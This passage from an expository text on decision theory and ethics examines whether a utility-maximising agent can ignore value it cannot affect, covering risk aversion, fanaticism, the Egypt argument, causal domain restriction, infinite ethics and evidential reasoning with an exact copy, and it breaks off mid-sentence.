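An agent that adds up welfare instead of averaging it may still be unable to ignore the distant galaxy, if it is cautious about risk. In the original derivation, utility was simply *F* + *K*, the value that the agent's act affects plus the value that it doesn't. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow utility to be any increasing function of that total:

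$$U = u(F + K)$$

If *u* is a straight line, *K* cancels as before. If *u* rises more and more slowly, the agent is risk-averse, because a gain adds less utility than an equal loss takes away. Tarsney points out that the axioms allow an agent that cares only about saving lives, and values every life equally, to prefer a 51 percent chance of saving 10 people to a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000.

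### A square-root utility function

Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of the total value in the world. It can choose between a sure gain of 10 units and a 50% chance of gaining 25.

| Background *K* | Utility of the sure gain | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | ½√25 + ½√0 = 2.5 |
| 1,000 | √1,010 ≈ 31.78 | ½√1,025 + ½√1,000 ≈ 31.82 |

If there is nothing of value elsewhere, the agent takes the sure gain. If the galaxy contains 1,000 units of value, the agent gambles, although its choice affects none of them. Its preference switches when *K*, the amount of value elsewhere, is 5.625 units.

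The curve is steep near zero but soon flattens, so the first 10 units add much more utility than the next 15. Around 1,000, the curve is almost straight over a range of 25 units, so the agent chooses almost entirely by expected gain, which is 12.5 units for the gamble and 10 for the sure thing.

An agent that doesn't know *K* has to average over the possibilities. If *K* is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, the sure gain has an expected utility of 17.47 and the gamble 17.16. The agent takes the sure gain because it is better by 0.66 when *K* is 0, whereas the gamble is better by only 0.04 when *K* is 1,000. The agent would have to be about 94.5 percent confident that *K* is 1,000 before it gambled.

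### Why exponential utility is an exception

Some risk-averse agents can ignore the galaxy. Suppose that

$$u(x) = -2^{-x/10}$$

This function rises towards zero as *x* grows, and it has a convenient property:

$$u(F+K) = 2^{-K/10}\,u(F)$$

The background multiplies the utility of every outcome by the same positive number, so it never changes how the acts rank. With no background, the sure gain of 10 has a utility of −0.5 and the gamble about −0.59. A background of 1,000 divides both figures by 2¹⁰⁰, and the sure gain is still better. The ranking also stays the same if *K* is uncertain but independent of what the acts yield, as long as the average of the multiplier is finite.

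If a known background is never to change a ranking, adding it can only rescale the agent's utilities or shift their zero point. Among continuous increasing utility functions, only linear and exponential ones meet this condition for every background *K*.

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) explains a serious drawback of the exponential. It levels off as things get better but falls without limit as they get worse. In this example, a certain loss of 100 units has a utility of −1,024, and a loss of 1,000 has a utility of about −1.3 × 10³⁰. The agent would therefore accept a certain loss of 100 to avoid a one-in-10²⁷ chance of losing 1,000.

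### Fanaticism and bounded utility

Tiny chances of large gains raise a similar problem. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000. She can buy bed nets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into building computers from positronium, a form of matter in which electrons pair with positrons. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has perhaps a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of one day making an enormous number of blissful lives possible.

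Fanaticism is the view that for any probability *ε* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a gamble with a chance *ε* of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. An agent with a straight-line utility function is fanatical, because it prefers the gamble as soon as *V* exceeds *v*/*ε*. The agent with the square-root function is also fanatical, but it requires a larger *V*.

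An agent can avoid this if its utility function is bounded, meaning that there are limits that its utilities never pass. Suppose that total value is never negative and

$$u(x) = \frac{x}{x+100}$$

which approaches 1 but never reaches it. With no background, a sure gain of 100 has a utility of 0.5. No prize is then large enough to make the agent give up that gain for a less than even chance.

With a good background, the agent is much more willing to take long shots. A sure gain of 100 then closes only part of a small remaining gap below the ceiling, and a sufficiently large prize would close nearly all of it. Some prize is large enough to tempt the agent whenever the chance of winning exceeds

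$$\frac{100}{K+200}$$

That is about one in 10,000 if *K* is a million, and one in 10¹⁸ if *K* is 10²⁰. A function that depends on the total and has both a floor and a ceiling is neither linear nor exponential, so some backgrounds will change some choices.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, gives a more realistic case. An agent with bounded utility who expects humanity to have a very good future may prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain. Saving the life would add hardly any utility, because utility would probably already be close to its upper bound.

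Refusing every such trade leads to a worse problem. Imagine a million equally likely states of the world, each containing 1,000,001 units of value. Someone offers to add one unit to every state and take 1,000,001 units from the first state. An agent will accept if it always prefers a sure unit to any one-in-a-million prospect. It then accepts the same deal for the second state, and so on through all million states. Each state has now gained a million units and lost 1,000,001, so the agent has one unit less for certain. It prefers what it started with, so its preferences are circular, like those in the money pump. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some options unranked, which an agent that maximises a utility function can't do.

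Russell describes an agent that has bounded utility but can still ignore the galaxy. It applies one bounded function to the value nearby and another to the value far away, then adds the results, so the far part cancels out of every local choice. But once the far part is close to its ceiling, no number of extra happy lives there can make up for a large loss here. Moving happy people between the two regions can also make the world better or worse, even if their lives stay just as good.

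### The Egypt argument for fanaticism

The original ancient Egypt objection was against average utilitarianism. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas give a version that applies to anyone who rejects fanaticism, including people who simply add up happy lives. Their argument uses two acts and a galaxy that neither act affects. In this example, the numbers are happy lives, and the columns are three possible states of the world.

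| | 50% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act *X* | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Act *Y* | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Galaxy | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| *X* plus the galaxy | 1,010 | 0 | 0 |
| *Y* plus the galaxy | 10 | 10 | 0 |

*X* is clearly better than *Y*, because it has a much higher chance of producing many more lives. If unaffected lives make no difference, *X* plus the galaxy is also better than *Y* plus the galaxy, so a 50 percent chance of 1,010 lives is better than a 51 percent chance of 10.

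The agent should always accept a slightly lower probability of winning if the prize grows enough. Suppose it starts with 10 lives for certain, and at each step gives up one chance in a million for a much larger number of lives. After 999,999 steps, it has a one-in-a-million chance of a gigantic number of lives. If every step is an improvement and betterness is transitive, this gamble is better than the 10 certain lives. With smaller steps, the same reasoning applies to any probability above zero, and this conclusion is called fanaticism.

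Anyone who rejects fanaticism must therefore reject one of the steps. At that step, *X* is better than *Y*, but *X* plus the galaxy is not better than *Y* plus the galaxy, so the galaxy changes which act is best even though neither act affects it.

### Russell's reply

The Egypt argument applies separability to risky options as well as to outcomes. Russell shows that this broader version conflicts with another principle that almost every decision theorist accepts.

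One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney compares a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads with another that pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first because both offer the same chance of winning at least $1, but only the second offers any chance of $2. The principle of stochastic dominance is that a dominating option is better than the one it dominates.

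Russell starts with *W*, the St Petersburg game described earlier, where the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Two other lotteries, *X* and *Y*, have the same odds, but each prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on). *W* dominates both, so it is better than either.

Suppose lottery *X* is here and lottery *Y* is in the galaxy. Separability implies that replacing *X* with *W* is an improvement whatever is in the galaxy, and that then replacing *Y* with *W* is a further improvement. So *W* in both places is better than *X* here and *Y* there.

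But Russell can arrange *X* and *Y* using an extra coin. Let *w* be the number of lives that *W* produces.

| Extra coin | *X* | *Y* | *X* and *Y* together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2*w* − 1 | 2*w* |
| Tails | 2*w* − 1 | 1 | 2*w* |

*X* and *Y* each have the required odds, but together they always produce 2*w* lives, the same number as *W* in both places. Separability and stochastic dominance therefore imply that one prospect is better than another that is exactly as good, which is impossible.

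Wilkinson's earlier case, in which a galaxy that matched one act's St Petersburg payoffs made the other act better, comes from the same line of reasoning. A fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance must also give up unrestricted separability, so a fanatic's choices can depend on unaffected events, as can those of people who reject fanaticism.

The conflict disappears if separability applies only to options with finitely many possible outcomes, and the Egypt argument requires only this restricted principle. But Russell doubts there is a good reason to accept the restricted principle without the full one. In the paper on Egyptology, Wilkinson adds that the restricted principle would still let a decision today depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game. It would also not cover most real uncertainty about the past, since even a value known to lie between 0 and 1,000 could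 be any of infinitely many numbers.

Wilkinson's own replacement is the weaker principle introduced earlier, which covers only statistically independent backgrounds. It avoids Russell's contradiction because *X* and *Y* are correlated. It also blocks the original Egypt argument, because there the galaxy does well in exactly the state where *X* does. Wilkinson uses a result of Tarsney's to rebuild the argument with an independent background.

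### How an uncertain background favours expected value

Suppose an agent can do nothing or take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. Neither option dominates the other, because only the gamble could save lives, but it could also cause a death.

Now add an uncertain background *K*, independent of the gamble, and pick any level *x* of total value. If the gamble succeeds, it lifts the total to *x* or more when *K* is up to 2 units short of *x*. If it fails, it drags the total below *x* when *K* is less than 1 unit above *x*. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble makes a total of at least *x* more likely when

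$$P(x-2 \le K < x) > P(x \le K < x+1)$$

The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the inequality holds at every *x* if the probability density of *K* always changes by less than a factor of 2 over a distance of 3. The gamble then dominates doing nothing, so any agent that prefers more value to less should take it, however risk-averse it is.

This also affects an agent with exponential utility. If it is cautious enough to refuse the gamble when there is no background, its expected utility with this background is minus infinity whichever option it chooses.

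A bell curve doesn't meet the condition, because its tails fall more and more steeply. Curves whose tails fall no faster than an exponential do meet it, if they are wide enough. Tarsney works through an example in which the agent is 95 percent sure that the background lies within 500 lives of zero. The gamble still has a 50 percent chance of causing a death, but the size of the prize and the chance of winning it vary.

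| Prize | Chance above which the gamble has higher expected value | Chance above which it dominates doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 lives | 0.025% | 0.30% |

For ordinary stakes, a modest amount of uncertainty about the background almost forces the agent to maximise expected value. The agent has much more freedom when the case for gambling depends on a small chance of a large prize. Tarsney estimates that if the chance of winning is below roughly one divided by the width of the background, no prize is large enough to make the gamble dominate saving one life for certain. He measures this width by the range that contains the middle half of the probability. If that range is a billion lives wide, the cut-off is about one in a billion.

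The real background is probably at least that uncertain for an agent that counts all the value in the universe, because the total depends on how many planets have inhabitants, and nobody knows that number to within many orders of magnitude. Some credence in a curve with heavy tails is also enough to give the agent's overall curve heavy tails, because a mixture of curves has tails as heavy as the heaviest among them.

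Heavy tails can also prevent *K* from simply cancelling out. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the evidence supports a probability distribution resembling a Cauchy distribution, a curve with tails so heavy that its expected value is undefined. If *K* is like this, the agent with the boat can't compare 10 + *E*[*K*] with 7 + *E*[*K*]. But saving ten people still dominates saving seven, because it shifts the whole curve 3 units further up.

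Zhao gives similar advice in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, without relying on a background. If agents consider the whole series of decisions they will face, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

### The repaired argument and the Indology objection

Wilkinson's Egypt argument uses Tarsney's result about independent background uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks that saving one life for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose also that their uncertainty about how well life went in ancient Egypt follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of a million lives. If the long shot would save enough lives, it dominates the certain option once this uncertainty is added to both. If independent events in Egypt make no difference to which option is better, the long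 shot must also be better without them, so fanaticism is true.

The same reasoning works for any two options with different finite expected values, because a wide enough background makes the one with the higher expected value dominate. Anyone who accepts both stochastic dominance and Wilkinson's principle must therefore be almost completely neutral about risk. This is a serious drawback of ignoring unaffected experience, at least for people who think some caution is reasonable. Wilkinson considers defending the weaker principle by saying that independence matters because correlated backgrounds change how risky an option is, but the principle itself leaves almost no room for caring about risk.

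Some people who reject fanaticism might accept the dependence on Egypt if it came only from uncertainty. They could say that a background can change a ranking only if it is uncertain. Wilkinson directs the Indology objection at them. Indology is the study of India's history and culture. Archaeologists know even less about the Indus Valley civilisation of 3300 to 1300 BCE than about ancient Egypt.

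Suppose an agent's uncertainty about the Indus Valley makes the long shot dominate, so the agent should take it. With many years of digging, the agent could find out exactly how well people's lives went there. It already knows that, whatever it found, it would then judge the long shot no better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson finds it deeply irrational to choose the long shot now despite knowing this.

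Russell replies that fanatics have the same problem, using a variant of the earlier case of two separate St Petersburg games. If the second game has slightly larger prizes, it dominates the first, so the fanatic prefers it. But any result it produces is finite, so the fanatic also knows that learning this result would always reverse the preference. The Indology objection therefore gives no special reason to accept fanaticism.

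An agent that maximises the expected value of a bounded utility function avoids the problem, because it evaluates each option under uncertainty by averaging its evaluations for each possible background. It therefore can't prefer the long shot overall if it would reject it against every background. But if its utility depends on a total that includes the background, learning what the background is can change its choice, so it may have a good reason to investigate.

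### An agent unsure how much experience matter contains

An agent with linear utility can ignore any unknown amount that the experience of particles adds to *K*, provided that expected values are finite and the agent's acts don't affect those particles. This differs from the earlier problem of small credences, in which the agent's acts might help or harm the particles.

An agent with square-root utility can't leave out unaffected experience, but a small doubt about panpsychism may determine its choice. Suppose *K* is 10²⁰ if particles have experience and, for simplicity, 0 if they don't. The agent again chooses between a sure gain of 10 and a 50% chance of 25. If particles have experience, the gamble is better by only about 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility. If they don't, the sure gain is better by 0.66. The agent should therefore take the sure gain unless it thinks the probability that particles lack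 experience is below about two in ten billion.

Doubt about whether particles have experience also limits how far they can strengthen the case for long shots through stochastic dominance. Suppose that, leaving particles aside, the agent's uncertainty about the background has the same shape as in Tarsney's example, with an average error of 1,000 lives. If particles have experience, the average error rises to 10²⁰ lives. The table shows the minimum probability at which a long shot with a large enough prize dominates saving one life for certain.

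| Confidence that particles have experience | Chance needed for the long shot to dominate |
|---|---|
| 0% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 100% | About 1 in 10²⁰ |

All these results assume that the background is independent of what the acts yield. The assumption is reasonable when the agent is rescuing villagers, but not when it is trying to help electrons. The electrons in the reservoir benefit only if electrons have experience, in which case there is also a vast amount of experience elsewhere. Wilkinson's principle therefore doesn't allow the agent to ignore the rest.

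This correlation can reverse a choice. Suppose there is a half chance that particles have experience, in which case *K* is 10¹², and that otherwise *K* is 0. An agent with square-root utility can either give the villagers a sure 10 units of welfare or do something that gives the electrons 10,000 units if they have experience. Helping the villagers raises its expected utility by about 1.6, compared with only 0.0025 for helping the electrons. If a coin toss instead decided whether people received the 10,000 units, expected utility would rise by about 25.

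The electrons' 10,000 units add so little because they are gained only if the world already contains a trillion units. If particles' lives were mostly miserable, a risk-averse agent whose utility function extended below zero would give the electrons extra weight, because any help would benefit them only in the world with the lower total.

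## The view that an agent should evaluate only what it can affect

If an agent cares about averages, inequality or risk, a galaxy it will never influence can change which act is best. The agent could prevent this by adopting the causal domain restriction, the rule that an agent should evaluate only the part of the world it can causally affect. Tarsney and Thomas take this part to be the agent's future light cone.

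An agent that simply adds up value in a finite world makes the same choices whether or not it ignores what it cannot affect, because that value cancels when it compares its options. Many other theories don't imply this cancellation, but an agent can add the restriction to any theory because it is a stipulation.

This view is most useful to averagists. An averagist choosing between the small village and the large one does not need to know how well off a million unreachable creatures are, and a couple deciding whether to have a child can ignore how well off the ancient Egyptians were. The view also helps risk-averse agents. The agent with square-root utility takes its sure gain of 10 units regardless of how much value exists elsewhere.

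Restricting an agent to evaluating only what it can affect is different from deleting a galaxy from its utility function, because an agent under the restriction would begin to count the galaxy if it came within reach.

### Infinitarian paralysis

The rule also seems to help if the universe is infinite. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom explains that on the standard Big Bang model, if space is flat or open and has the simplest overall shape, it is infinite and contains infinitely many planets. Each planet has some chance of producing intelligent life, so there would almost certainly be infinitely many people, with infinitely many of them happy and infinitely many miserable.

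Suppose an agent with one boat can save ten people or seven. In the usual arithmetic of infinite quantities,

$$\infty + 10 = \infty + 7 = \infty$$

so the total amount of good is the same either way. No finite act changes the total amount of bad either. Bostrom calls this problem infinitarian paralysis, because it seems to make every act equally good, even causing a genocide and preventing one.

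Subtracting the bad from the good doesn't help. If infinitely many people are at 1 and infinitely many at −1, the answer depends on how someone groups them:

$$(1+1-1)+(1+1-1)+\dots = +\infty$$

$$(1-1-1)+(1-1-1)+\dots = -\infty$$

Both sums include everyone, so there is no fact about which total is correct. Averagists have a similar problem, since saving three more people does not change the average of an infinite population. These problems arise even if the agent thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the universe is infinite, because the expected amount of good is then infinite whatever it does.

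The causal domain restriction seems to solve this problem. Bostrom imagines an endless line of people, with welfare levels alternating between 1 and −1 along the line, and an agent that can raise one person from 1 to 2. The total for the whole line is undefined whether or not the agent helps, but the value of the part it can affect rises from 1 to 2, so under the restriction it should help. According to current physics, the agent's future light cone, the region it could affect, probably contains a finite number of lives, so the sums inside it are finite.

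### A small chance of infinite effects

Current physics might be wrong, and Bostrom argues that a reasonable agent should give this some probability. Suppose there is a probability *q* that either trip in the boat would somehow bring about infinitely much good. The expected values of the two trips are then

$$(1-q)\times 10 + q\times\infty = \infty$$

$$(1-q)\times 7 + q\times\infty = \infty$$

This is true even if *q* is 10⁻³⁰. If the infinite effects include both good and bad ones, the expected values are undefined. So the paralysis returns even though the agent evaluates only what it might affect.

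It would be hard to defend a rule that the agent counts nothing outside its future light cone, even if causes can travel faster than light. Suppose engineers build a transmitter that very probably works faster than light, and its signal would switch off a machine that is torturing someone beyond the cone. Under this rule, the agent would have no reason to send the signal. The rule might not even keep the sums finite, because in some cosmologies, such as a steady-state universe, a future light cone contains infinitely many lives.

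Bostrom also considers ignoring every possibility that involves infinite value, a policy he calls "infinity shades". By itself, this can distort ordinary decisions. He imagines an official who can fund either physicists at Oxford studying a theory on which the universe is infinite or physicists at Cambridge studying one on which it is finite. Oxford's application is slightly better, but funding research on a theory does more good if the theory is true. The official funds Cambridge because the policy excludes every world in which Oxford's theory is true.

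Combining the shades with the causal restriction reduces the distortion. The official then has to ignore only the possibility of *causing* infinite value, which is less likely than the possibility that infinite value exists somewhere. The official could therefore weigh Oxford's theory fairly, as long as no one can affect the infinite part of the universe it describes. Bostrom still regards the combination as ad hoc, and it would lead an agent that could help infinitely many people to choose badly.

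### Improving the world or one's own part of it

On the endless line, the agent ought to help even though helping does not increase the total value of the world. Bostrom considers this a drawback for people who think that acts are right because they increase that total.

Tarsney and Thomas make a broader version of the objection. Consequentialism is attractive largely because making the world better is an obvious reason to act. It is much less clear why anyone should improve their own future light cone if this makes the world as a whole worse. In the two-village example, with a million creatures at 0 elsewhere, the large village gives the higher worldwide average. An averagist who follows the restriction still founds the small one, and so picks the worse world by averagism's own standard.

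People often have good reasons to favour what is theirs. A father may save his daughter before two strangers because he loves her, and most people would think less of him if he didn't. That reason doesn't apply to the region of space and time that light from a person's present position could reach, because nobody loves a region for being reachable.

Tarsney and Thomas trace the objection to Broad's *The Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics* (1914), which discusses the theories of Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore. Moore defined a right act by its consequences alone. An act's motive precedes its consequences, so on his definition the motive can affect how good the total state of affairs is but not whether the act is right. Broad points out that looking only at consequences could miss a difference in value. Even if two motives are worthless in themselves, adding each to the same consequences might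 produce wholes of different value, since the value of a whole need not be the sum of the values of its parts.

The same objection applies to averagism. Adding a village whose people are all at welfare level 4 raises a world's average if it was below 4 and lowers it if it was above 4. The objection doesn't affect people who add up value in a finite world, since for them a better light cone always means a better world, but they didn't need the restriction in the first place.

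### Two agents who agree about everything

The restriction can also set people with the same values against each other. Tarsney and Thomas give an example, which they credit to Wlodek Rabinowicz (1989), of two agents who know all the facts and each want the highest average welfare within their own future light cone.

A chooses first, between creating one of two people:

- *X*: one person at welfare 0, who will die before B chooses.
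- *Y*: one person at welfare −1, who will live after B chooses.

B then chooses between two groups, who will also live after B's choice:

- *Z*: three people at welfare 5.
- *W*: one person at welfare 6.

A counts everyone in the example. B counts *Y* but not *X*, because *X* is in the past by the time B chooses.

| Outcome | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| *X* and *W* | 3 | 6 |
| *X* and *Z* | 3.75 | 5 |
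| *Y* and *Z* | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| *Y* and *W* | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If A chooses *X*, B will ignore it and choose *W*, since 6 is more than 5. If A chooses *Y*, B has to include someone at −1 in its average, and the three people in *Z* offset that bad life more than the one person in *W* does. So B will choose *Z*. A can predict these choices and prefers *Y* and *Z*, with an average of 3.5, to *X* and *W*, with an average of 3, so it creates the person at −1.

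Both agents would have preferred *X* and *Z*, which A values at 3.75 and B at 5, to the actual outcome, which each values at 3.5. Someone has a life worse than nothing only because A needed to change the result of B's calculation.

The restriction causes this problem, though averagism contributes. If B also counted the dead, it would choose *Z* after *X*, since 3.75 is more than 3, and A could safely choose *X*. Two total utilitarians who followed the restriction would also end up with *X* and *Z*, because B would prefer 15 units to 6 whatever A had done.

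If A and B are the same agent at different times, that agent might avoid the problem by making a plan and sticking to it. Tarsney and Thomas mention this remedy, which philosophers call resolute choice. Designers could perhaps build this into a machine. The machine would then sometimes have to choose *Z* when it rated *W* higher at that moment, so it would not be following the restriction as stated.

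A defender could also accept the result. Fullhart argues that philosophers are wrong to reject a theory merely because it is self-defeating, meaning that people who follow it bring about avoidable outcomes that are bad by its own standards. Such a theory can still be consistent and tell people what to do. If Fullhart is right, the example does not refute the restriction, but it is still a reason to prefer a rule that would let A and B cooperate, if there is one.

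### Moving suffering out of reach

A further problem seems to arise if an agent's choice can determine which things count. Suppose a hundred creatures are in pain, and the rest of their lives will contain −500 units of welfare. The agent can cure them completely, which would reduce other people's welfare by 50 units. Or it can leave them in pain and put them on a ship that will soon be too far away for anyone to help, which would reduce other people's welfare by 20 units.

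| Act | Value of what the agent can reach when it chooses | Value of what it can still reach after the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Cure the creatures | −50 | −50 |
| Send them away | −520 | −20 |

If the agent evaluates everything it can reach when it chooses, it counts the creatures and cures them. If it evaluates only what it will still be able to reach afterwards, it sends them away. Sending them away is not an acceptable way to deal with suffering, so what the agent evaluates has to be the same for every option.

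The future light cone meets this condition, because its position at the time of choice doesn't depend on what the agent then does. But the agent will have a different cone tomorrow, and anything that passes out of reach today will drop out of its later evaluations. An agent or its enemies can therefore influence those evaluations by arranging what passes out of reach and when. A does this to B by creating a person who will live late enough to count in B's later evaluations.

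### Large populations within reach

Even if averagists accept these drawbacks, the restriction may not let them ignore populations they hardly affect. Tarsney and Thomas point out that an agent's future light cone also contains large populations that most choices hardly change. A decision about bed nets, for example, might change which wild animals are born over the next century without much changing how many there are at each level of welfare. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that these populations include at least 10¹² mammals and 10¹⁴ vertebrates. An averagist would still have to take their average welfare into account.

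If atoms are welfare subjects, the restriction achieves even less. The galaxies within reach contain very roughly 4.5 × 10⁷⁸ atoms, so the average welfare in the region the agent can affect is still practically that of an atom.

The agent could count only beings whose welfare it can change. An electron whose experience depends on its mass, and so never varies, would then be excluded even if the agent held it in its hand. But nobody knows whether electrons' experience is like that, so the averagist would have to answer one of the hardest questions about panpsychism before deciding how many people should live in a valley.

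### Comparing worlds by their differences

Adding up all the value in an infinite universe fails because the totals are infinite or undefined. An agent can avoid the totals by comparing two outcomes person by person and adding up the differences. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call this principle Sum of Differences. They ask whether an infinite universe undermines the case for prioritising the far future, but the principle applies to any choice.

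Let *l* be anything that can have value, such as a person or a region of space, and let *Vᵢ(l)* be its value in outcome *i*. Outcome *i* is better than outcome *j* if

$$\sum_l \bigl(V_i(l) - V_j(l)\bigr) > 0$$

The sum must be the same whatever order the agent adds the terms in, although it can be infinite. A person who doesn't exist in an outcome counts as 0 in that outcome.

In one of Tarsney and Wilkinson's examples, infinitely many people have the following levels of welfare:

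| | First person | Second person | Third person | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1, so the first outcome is better. The agent would get the same answer by counting only the first three people. Whenever two outcomes differ for only finitely many people, it can ignore everyone else.

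This gives an additive agent the main benefit expected of the restriction in an infinite universe, without limiting evaluation to what the agent can affect. People beyond its reach still count, but they contribute a difference of zero. The first outcome is a better *world* than the second, so the objection that Tarsney and Thomas trace to Broad does not arise. The agent also cannot improve its score by putting creatures on a ship, because their pain is part of the comparison wherever they are.

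This approach helps averagists less. In a footnote, Tarsney and Thomas suggest that when two infinite populations differ only finitely, averagists could add up welfare above a critical level set by the background population's average welfare. Averagists would still need to know that average, if an infinite population has one, so the Egyptians and the aliens would be relevant again.

### Infinite effects that nobody can predict

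The agent at the dam doesn't know exactly what its acts will lead to, so it has to compare chances as well as outcomes. Tarsney and Wilkinson extend their principle to gambles by comparing, for each *l*, the probability of each level of value *v*. Gamble *i* is better than gamble *j* if

$$\sum_{v,\,l} v\,\bigl(P_i(V(l)=v)-P_j(V(l)=v)\bigr) > 0$$

again whatever the order of the terms. They illustrate this with two gambles, which give the following expected values:

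| | First person | Second person | Third person | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second gamble | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each of the others has the same 50 percent chance of a life at 1 under both gambles, so they don't affect the comparison. The first three people have a total of 3 under the first gamble and 2 under the second, so the first gamble is better.

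The agent's choice might still affect how those other people actually fare. For example, a coin flip might decide whether they benefit, and the choice might determine whether they need heads or tails. It matters only that the choice leaves each person's chances unchanged.

This helps with one way people might really affect infinitely many lives. On some versions of the leading cosmological model, random fluctuations will go on producing brains, and even whole galaxies, long after every star has burned out. Opening the floodgate slightly changes the pull of gravity, so it might change which of these brains come to exist and what they experience. But nobody has any idea how. The probability that a particular brain appears at a particular place and time is the same whether the gate is open or shut, so the agent can leave all these brains out of its evaluation.

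### Infinite effects that someone could predict

Other possibilities are more troublesome. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention speculation that a future civilisation might create new universes, or simulate infinitely many minds by running infinitely many calculations in a finite time. Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive also makes it more likely that someone will one day do this. A decision about nuclear weapons might have that effect, though what a person eats for breakfast probably has no predictable effect of this kind. The agent's choice could also change the prospects of infinitely many people if it counts as evidence of what similar agents do elsewhere, as some decision theorists believe.

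If all the new lives would be good, raising the probability that they exist from 50 to 51 percent is clearly an improvement. It adds 0.01 units of expected value for each of infinitely many people at welfare 1, so the total gain is infinite. But the gain would also be infinite if the probability rose by only one in a trillion. No finite loss could outweigh it, so the agent would let the village drown to achieve even that tiny increase.

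Such an agent also violates the continuity axiom, as the strict lexical view of suffering does, because for it no gamble between gaining the infinite lives and losing the village is exactly as good as leaving things as they are.

If the new population would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, the differences are 0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and so on. These differences have no sum independent of their order, so the principle doesn't rank the options. Tarsney and Wilkinson think many decisions about the long-term future may be like this. They hope a stronger principle will rank the options in most of these cases, but admit that nobody has found the right one.

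### What to line up with what

To add up the differences between two worlds, the agent has to decide which things in one correspond to which things in the other. Bostrom describes a hotel with infinitely many rooms and one guest in each. In one arrangement, the guests' welfare levels are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on. In the other, they are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on.

If we compare the arrangements room by room, the first is infinitely better, because it is never worse and is better in every third room. But the two are equally good for the guests themselves, since both contain infinitely many guests at welfare 1 and infinitely many at welfare 0, and the guests could get from one arrangement to the other by changing rooms without anyone's welfare changing.

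Tarsney and Wilkinson report that this conflict is unavoidable. It can't be true both that a change that is better for every person always improves the world and that a change that is better at every point in space and time always does. Most people would keep the principle about persons, because places have no interests. The choice is harder for panpsychists, who might compare worlds by human beings, particles or regions of a field, and could get a different ranking from each.

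There is also a limit on how complete any ranking of infinite worlds can be. Consider two modest conditions:

- If two worlds contain the same people and everyone is better off in one of them, that world is better.
- If finitely many people swap levels of welfare, the world is neither better nor worse.

Tarsney and Wilkinson cite a proof that any ranking that meets both conditions either leaves some pairs of worlds unranked or cannot be explicitly described. An agent that leaves pairs unranked violates the completeness axiom. So designers could not give a machine an explicit rule that ranks all infinite worlds and meets both conditions.

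### Giving infinite worlds a number

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) tries to keep the idea that each infinite world has a total value. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which include the ordinary real numbers as well as infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Bostrom explored this approach earlier and thanks Ord for suggesting the use of running totals.

For an endless row of people at welfare 1, the running totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on. This sequence defines an infinite number that Ord calls ω. If everyone is at 2, the total is 2ω. Unlike with ordinary infinity, adding to ω makes it larger. If the rest of the universe is worth ω, saving ten people brings the total to ω + 10 and saving seven brings it to ω + 7. The difference is 3, the same as for the agent with the boat in a finite world.

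An agent can still make the comparison when the background values don't settle towards a total. Suppose the values along the row are 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on. The running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on, swinging further in both directions. Mathematicians can construct the hyperreals in more than one way, and the total is infinitely good on some constructions and infinitely bad on others. But if an agent makes one person better off by 7 units, the total rises by exactly 7 on every construction, so the agent can know that it has improved the world without knowing whether the world is good or bad overall.

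To apply this to space, Ord adds up the value inside a sphere and lets the sphere grow until it has covered everything. The sphere needs a centre, and physicists don't think the universe has one. Ord says the method would need a lot more work before it could handle a physically realistic universe. It also ranks no more pairs of worlds than simpler methods that compare running totals, unless someone arbitrarily chooses one construction of the hyperreals.

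Ord's approach is also fanatical, because it ranks any chance of an infinite good above every finite good. His best guess is that the remedy lies in limits on how much morality can demand, so that people are sometimes permitted to choose an option that isn't the best. This would not help an agent that maximises a utility function based on his totals, because such an agent always chooses the best option.

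## The view that an agent can influence what it cannot cause

An agent can leave a distant galaxy out of its calculations only if its choice gives it no evidence about what happens there. The choice may give it such evidence if someone in the galaxy reasons exactly as the agent does.

### An exact copy in an unreachable galaxy

Suppose the agent at the dam is a computer program that always gives the same output for the same input. In the galaxy 20 billion light years away, an identical program controls an identical dam and gets identical readings tonight. No signal will ever pass between them, but if the program here opens its gate, so does the one there, just as two calculators both show 391 for 17 × 23. The LessWrong post *can you control the past* describes a similar case, in which a deterministic AI system wants money only for itself and has a perfect, distant copy.

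To work out an act's expected utility, an agent weights each outcome by its probability if the agent does the act. Decision theorists disagree about what that "if" means. On evidential decision theory, the agent uses the probability of the outcome given that it does the act:

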